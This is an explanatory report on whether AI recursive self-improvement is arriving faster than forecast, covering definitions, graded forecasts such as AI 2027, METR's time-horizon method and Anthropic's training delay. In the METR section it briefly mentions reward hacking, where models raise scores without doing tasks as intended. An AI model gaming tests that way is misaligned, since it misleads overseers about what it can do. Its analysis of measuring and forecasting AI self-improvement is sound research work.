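# Is AI recursive self-improvement arriving faster or slower than expected, and which benchmarks would test it?

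## What recursive self-improvement means and what would count as its arrival

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improving the process that produces AI systems, so that each gain makes the next one easier or faster. A program rewriting its own code is only one form it could take. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement of AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computers, in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process acts on itself and has no philosophical meaning.

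The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

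This argument has a gap. A better designer may build a successor that is only slightly better, because the easy improvements are made first. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, machines can keep improving their successors without any explosion. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists Chalmers's wording and about thirty others alongside Good's.

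Recursive self-improvement was speculation for decades. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it stopped being abstract only recently, once AI could program, do mathematics, use tools and work coherently for long periods.

### How companies build a model, and where AI takes part

To build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, a company first gathers huge amounts of text, code and images and filters out the useless part. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of that material, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in practice environments, such as repairing a broken program. Software or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever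 led to good grades.

These steps involve a great deal of trial and error. Researchers test changes on small models and use the few that work in the next large training run. All of this depends on infrastructure, which includes the chips and the software that spreads a run across them and restarts it after a crash.

AI R&D covers all of this research and engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides it roughly between two jobs. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets.

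AI now takes part in most of AI development. Language models filter training data and grade answers on a massive scale, work that once needed human judgement. One company employee at the workshop was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Older models also write training material for newer ones. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at the launch of GPT-5 that this foreshadowed an RSI loop. AI also helps fix infrastructure problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days.

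The evidence is thinner elsewhere. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found little data on how well AI can oversee a large training run. It cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. Humans still mostly choose what to work on. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' activity into six phases of research. Agent use rose across the phases between January and August 2026, but agents still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

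### Four things that share a name

People who disagree about whether RSI has begun often mean different things by it. The most modest meaning is AI that helps researchers. In the case of the employee with the thousand environments, a person decided what to build and why, and AI multiplied the output. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, calls this "weak recursion" and describes it as common throughout the history of technology. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the equipment for laying more railway. AI has helped people develop AI in this way for years. Toner and colleagues note that some observers consider this no more remarkable than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

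AI that does whole research tasks is a bigger step, because the researcher leaves the choice of method to the AI as well as the typing. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Anthropic similarly says that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising.

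Nobody has publicly shown AI running the whole process. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. An example of full automation would be a company whose models kept improving at the usual pace while all its researchers were away for a year. The term could refer to any of three milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which Cunningham includes. Cotra defines "adequacy" as the point when AIs can just barely keep a field going without people, "parity" as when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" as when removing the humans would raise productivity.

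Recursive self-improvement can also mean a loop in which AI speeds up its own development more with each round, which is what Good had in mind. Suppose a company takes twelve months to build each generation of model. If AI help cuts that to nine months and it stays at nine, the company has had a one-off speed-up. If the following generation takes six months and the one after that four, and each improves on the last by the same amount, then each generation is speeding up work on the next.

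According to *Iron Makes Iron*, the evaluation organisation METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. That is a large change, but one doubling does not show whether another will follow. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. The studies it surveys do not establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

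Full automation of AI research and accelerating progress can each happen without the other. AI could take over every research job and still make steady or slowing progress if the remaining problems get harder as fast as the researchers get better. A company's progress could also speed up round after round while people still choose the research directions. Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishes "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its own successor, from "prosaic" RSI, in which AI companies' productivity gains compound.

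### Whose definition, and which level

Anthropic has the most demanding definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), reserving the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI uses the term for AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances, and the company does not know how to achieve "full RSI" safely. RAND's definition is broader still, covering AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. Read literally, RAND's definition has already been met, because the same paper finds that AI is automating significant parts of AI research. Yet Sarma and colleagues still describe RSI as something that might begin.

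"The Last AI Built by Humans", a September 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, proposes a five-level scale instead of a threshold. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI system at the first level carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the second, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Further up, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the fifth, it persistently refines the methods by which AI improves. An improvement counts only if it outlasts a single task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify. The paper gives no timetable, and its authors expect software engineering to advance through the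 levels more easily than robotics or scientific discovery.

Under RAND's wording, a system at the lowest of these levels would probably count, while under Anthropic's, only one at or near the top would. The scale ranks autonomy, not speed, so a level-five system could improve slowly, and a company using a level-one system could make rapid progress.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a distinction that Duan and colleagues draw between structural and effective recursion. In structural recursion, a change that a system inherits goes on to control a later round of improvement. In effective recursion, the change also produces better successors, on comparable budgets and under independent assessment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot learning to grasp. A robot that grips better after practice has gained a skill, but its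 improvement is recursive only if it also revises the way it learns.

Effective recursion is the more useful standard for arrival, largely because of its condition about budgets. AI companies spend more on computing every year, and more computing improves models whether or not AI has improved the research. Critics of the METR finding made this objection. METR is confident that larger training runs do not explain the acceleration, but *Iron Makes Iron* argues that the computing power used to run AI agents on research has also grown enormously.

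RSI may have no clear arrival date. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and that in an important sense it is already under way.

### Terms for measuring it

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | How much more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it | In a March 2026 poll at Anthropic, the median of 130 research staff estimated about four times as much output |
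| Progress multiplier | How many times faster AI capability improves with AI help than it would without | An advance that takes one year, and would have taken two without AI, gives a multiplier of 2 |
| Full automation of AI R&D | The point at which AI could carry on AI R&D at least as well with no human researchers | The company whose researchers leave for a year and whose models improve just as fast |
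| Verifiable task | A task whose result a computer can check automatically and quickly | Making a training program run faster while it still passes the same correctness tests |
| Harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent | DeepSeek's harness, which CNA describes as letting models run code and use external software |
| Saturation | The state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them | CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later |

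The progress multiplier is easy to confuse with uplift, but it is usually much smaller. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project still needs 55% of its original time, so it gets done only 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a task that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

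*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers who work on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that rewrite the harness (prompts, tools and memory) while the underlying model stays frozen. Such a loop can be recursive and still be limited by what the frozen model can do.

### Early or late, compared with what?

The claim that recursive self-improvement is arriving "faster than expected" can be checked only with a named forecast, a specific quantity, and a date on which to compare the two. The forecast must be named because forecasters disagreed with one another and have revised their views. The quantity must be specified because coding skill, uplift and the pace of progress can change independently.

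How closely AI progress matched expectations in the summer of 2026 depends heavily on the measure chosen. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, implied that by July 2026 the best AI would succeed at 80% of coding tasks that take a skilled person around 11 hours. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* compares that length with two other figures. The first, extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, is about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for its GPT-6 Astra. The second, the equivalent length for research tasks that OpenAI staff gave their models in July, is roughly 15 minutes. The forecast was therefore close by the index but 44 times too high by OpenAI's internal record.

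Naam takes this as a warning against calling *AI 2027* "on track", but grants that the comparison is not like for like. The forecast concerned benchmark-style coding tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear test of success, while a researcher's everyday requests often lack both qualities. The 15-minute figure therefore does not refute the forecast, but it is evidence against treating a long benchmark horizon as a sign that AI can do a researcher's day of work unaided.

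Comparing progress with a company's own goal gives a third answer. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026, and it announced on time that it had met that goal. But a company's goal is not a neutral forecast, and OpenAI itself decided what counted as meeting this one.

Testing for RSI takes several kinds of evidence. Dated forecasts show what people expected. Measurements of task length show how large a piece of work a model can finish by itself, and automatically scored benchmarks show whether it can do the parts of AI R&D that a computer can grade. Those benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, as Chan and colleagues point out, and barely measure the choice of research ideas. Open-ended research tests are therefore needed too, although they are harder to score. Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems come closest to testing RSI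 in the strict sense, which requires that an inherited change make the next round better on the same budget. Games and 3D modelling help measure generality, meaning how far a system's skill carries over to kinds of task it was not trained for.

Records and surveys from inside AI companies can measure uplift. Trends in overall capability can show whether models are improving faster, but not by themselves whether AI research or extra computing power is the cause. Researchers can use such measurements in economic models to estimate whether the loop would speed up or die down. The results depend on assumptions about how AI R&D works, and Toner and colleagues found experts so divided over those assumptions that new data alone may not resolve their disagreement.

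## What forecasters expected and how their forecasts have been graded

The most detailed public forecast of recursive self-improvement is a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until it builds superintelligence at the end of 2027. The story includes dates and numbers, so people can check it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on a forecasting platform run by RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

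OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By late 2025 it has Agent-1, a model that is especially good at this and was trained with roughly 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. At the end of 2026, the company's software research goes about 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. Agent-2 raises this multiplier to 3 in January 2027. Agent-3 arrives in March and writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it at around 30 times human speed, but the multiplier only reaches 4 because the copies must wait for computing power to run their experiments. The multiplier reaches 10 by the middle of the year. Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, follows, and then superintelligence by the end of the year.

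The authors built the story around 2027 as the most likely single year, but not all of them expected this to happen then. Kokotajlo has since said that their timelines were longer than that when they published, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The most likely year can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread thinly over decades. If this does not happen in 2027, the scenario will have been wrong, but that will be much weaker evidence against its authors' stated beliefs.

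### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions and estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. A score of 100% would have meant that events were on schedule, and 50% that they were taking twice as long. At 65%, a milestone set for the end of 2027, 33 months after the scenario's publication, would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. The group expected a later date, around mid-2030, because it thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

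The 65% is an average of very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, progress fell well short of the forecast. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out and was expected to reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. For the length of coding task that AI can complete, the forecast was graded at either 104% or 66%, depending on which of two curves is used, because the originally published graph contained an error.

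The result also depends on the method of averaging. The mean of all fifteen predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which is better evidence of how much companies are spending than of what their models can do. The predictions were therefore averaged by category instead, which produced the lower figure.

The prediction closest to recursive self-improvement did worst. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. This was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, the starting point for the comparison. A METR trial had found that AI tools of that period made experienced open-source programmers slower. The uplift figure was better evidence than the headline result of whether the loop had started. In February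 2026 there was little sign that AI was speeding up AI research by much.

A wider group of forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey designed partly to track the *AI 2027* worldview. Participants expected the top SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did.

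Later regradings were more favorable to the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July 2026 raising the 65% to about 75%, and in August the project settled on a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in what they counted, since the August version dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The project had already pushed its dates back before the February grading. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Kokotajlo's own estimate moved to "around 2030", and the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034, as reported in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology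 humanity ever builds'*.

This lasted about three months. By then the project's main milestone was the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of tasks he assumed an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one.

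By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had found a method they preferred. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, and assumes that the part of it above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecasts an automated coder in May 2028.

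Two other methods, based on task length and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the inputs were largely personal guesses, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a footnote that the authors may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing beliefs. Their final medians also differed by more than two years, with Kokotajlo at November 2027, Brendan Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030.

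The largest change came in November 2026. On the 5th, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into an AI-driven progress multiplier of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive of their own August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

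All of the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They roughly mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, which is close to what Cotra calls parity. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

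They used several methods to arrive at 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress linearly gave a date before the end of 2027, as did extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated. Extending the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028 instead. They also returned to their August model and kept only the simulated futures in which the multiplier reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a multiplier of 1.2 in May moved the date later. Most of these estimates depend on data from a single company, so they are less independent than they look.

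The model gave less than a 4% chance to an event that, according to a new report, has now happened, so either the model was wrong or the report is. The forecasters mostly blame their model. Outsiders cannot easily check the report because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of those now revising their forecasts should have done so months ago, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along.

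### Other forecasters, companies and sceptics

Some specialists expected much less from 2026. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, forecast that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year. METR's central estimate is far higher, but METR also said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the AI-driven acceleration would be 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. His forecast looks too low, but the evidence does not rule it out.

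A similar surprise prompted the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Its author had forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Early that year, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, leaving ten months for the one doubling needed to reach 24. The author does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the tests contain few tasks that long.

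Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that it is unlikely to come true. In October 2025, alongside its research-intern goal, OpenAI set the far more demanding goal of a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

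In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that an intelligence explosion would occur between 2027 and 2029. A two-year scorecard of the essay marks the first prediction "open", because AI was strong at coding but nobody had demonstrated AI doing research from start to finish. It marks the second "pending". Aschenbrenner also expected American companies to build a lasting lead through secret algorithms. The scorecard marks this prediction wrong, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

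Most of these predictions don't define the pace of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of forecasters, measures it by "effective compute", the extra computing power an earlier team would have needed to match a newer model using the team's own algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. Because larger budgets and better algorithms both raise effective compute, a rise is not by itself a sign of recursive self-improvement.

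In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He was speaking for himself. Mother Jones describes this as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years. The prediction is about AI's effects on the world, which depend on security and politics as well as research speed, so the absence of such an event by May 2027 would be little evidence about whether AI was accelerating its own development.

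The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in November 2025, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and probably not this decade. He considered *AI 2027* a work of fiction with thin reasoning behind it, and cited Kokotajlo's longer timelines as support. Kokotajlo has since returned to a 2027 forecast, so his timelines no longer support Marcus's case, but Marcus's own prediction stands and will be easy to score because it gives dates.

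In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that forecasts built on benchmarks do not match everyday work at OpenAI. He adds that this gap widened between June and October 2026, and that data from Google suggest a similar one. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable records. Naam and METR therefore rely mostly on evidence from different companies, and both could be right.

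| Who and when | What they predicted | By when | What has happened or been said since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI doing an AI researcher's work, then an intelligence explosion | 2027, then 2027–29 | Open and pending in a two-year scorecard |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Software research 1.9 times as fast; a superhuman coder; superintelligence | End of 2026; March 2027; end of 2027 | About 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026 and 70–90% in August; five months ahead on AI-driven speed-up in November |
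| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Redwood Research considered it unlikely |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A research intern, then an automated researcher | September 2026, then March 2028 | OpenAI says it met the first; the second is open |
| Marcus, November 2025 | No AGI | January 2029, and probably 2030 | Not yet due |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 | The authors moved most of their dates earlier during 2026 |
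| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | End of 2026 | Well below METR's central estimate |
| Clark | 60% chance of recursive self-improvement | End of 2028 | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, more likely than not | 2027 | Zvi puts it at under 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | A "reasonable chance" of mass deaths or an overthrown government | About May 2027 | An outlier, according to Mother Jones |
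| Naam, November 2026 | AI does far less in real work than forecasts and benchmarks imply | No date | Rests on OpenAI and Google data, with little from Anthropic |

### Late on benchmarks, early on speed

In February, AI progress was running at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, yet in November the forecast was five months behind reality. These figures seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. The February score compares how far AI had come with how far *AI 2027* predicted it would have come. The November figure concerns how much AI was speeding up the work at that moment, which can be ahead of the forecast even when overall progress is behind it.

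By the end of 2025, nine months after the scenario was published, AI had covered about six months of it, or 65% of the predicted pace. If AI then began advancing at one and a half times the scenario's pace, it would need another six months to catch up. Anyone grading the scenario during those six months would correctly report that AI was behind schedule but advancing faster than predicted.

The multipliers also cover different kinds of progress. Those in *AI 2027* apply only to algorithms, meaning better methods, and exclude growth in computing power. The 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report applies to overall progress. If half of all progress normally comes from algorithms, and AI speeds up only that half, algorithmic progress must run 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to run 1.7 times as fast. The figure to compare with the scenario is then 2.4, which is higher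 than the 1.9 the scenario reaches by the end of 2026.

No single benchmark tracks the work that matters most to research speed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times longer than those in METR's tests if the results were cheap and easy to check. The actual ratio was about twenty. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the ones AI could handle were two to three times shorter than in METR's tests. A company that can turn much of its research into checkable engineering might therefore speed up a great deal while its models still fall short on messier work. In that case, *AI 2027* would have underestimated how fast the company would progress and overestimated how soon its models could replace a researcher.

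Alternatively, one of the measurements may be wrong. The February estimate of uplift relied heavily on surveys and judgement, and the November estimate relies on a report whose main evidence is secret. Both the 17% and the five-month lead could shrink as better data comes in.

### What happens to the dates if a company slows down

All these forecasts assume something about how aggressively companies will develop AI. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than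 a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and a training run that starts in January can use their results. Anthropic's competitors have not stopped either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and if another company is going to reach a dangerous capability first, a pause at Anthropic does not change the date.

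Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the delay independently. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October IPO filing that it was postponing a training run by more than a month. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast after that filing, so some of the delay was public before they settled on 2027.

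Anthropic's own rule imposes a wait of only a few days and binds no other company, so it will not affect the grading of any forecast in the table. The law Amodei wants from Congress might. It would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. The project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If Congress imposed one and 2027 passed without such a system, nobody could say whether the forecast had been wrong.

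## How long a task AI can complete

Kokotajlo, Lifland and many other forecasters have relied on METR's time horizon when setting their dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks by November 2026.

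In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a note correcting some misunderstandings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task a model can manage, not how long it can work alone. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at once. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

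### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks, too few people succeed, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the task lengths are such estimates.

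The tasks range from looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia to solving AI research problems that take a person at least eight hours. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR puts a model in a harness, gives it much the same instructions as the people had, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended.

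The last step is to fit a curve. Let *t* be the human time for a task and *p* the model's chance of completing it. METR assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the α and β that best fit the model's successes and failures, then calculates the task length *t* at which the predicted chance of success is 50% or 80%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, every doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same number.

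The numbers in this table are all made up. They describe a hypothetical model that has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, and whose odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
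| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is one hour, because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the model reaches those odds when tasks are a quarter as long. The gap is wider when a model's odds fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This implies that doubling the length of a task cut its odds of success by only about a third.

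A 50% chance on two-hour tasks could mean that a model solves half of them every time, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR says it is somewhere in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, while METR's formula would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

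### A trend that depends on where it starts

In its March 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Runaway self-improvement might produce a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date, but there was no sign of one in the data up to then.

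In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR also removed or fixed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The table gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon on each set of tasks.

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
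|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original scores for models from before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks more than twice as fast if the trend line starts in 2024 instead of 2019. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, so its upper end is just below the old estimate.

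The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is poor evidence of recursive self-improvement. GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, had a horizon of under ten minutes, so models could hardly do AI research. More likely, growth sped up because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

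By November 2026 that slowdown had not come. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. This is not a clear acceleration, because it falls between the two doubling times that Time Horizon 1.1 had already reported, 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the time horizons of public models do not yet show it. They may lag behind, because METR's study of Anthropic included unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out.

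### Running out of hard tasks

METR can find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails often enough. The tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 longer tasks, but METR timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. So for the strongest models, the result depends on a few tasks of uncertain length.

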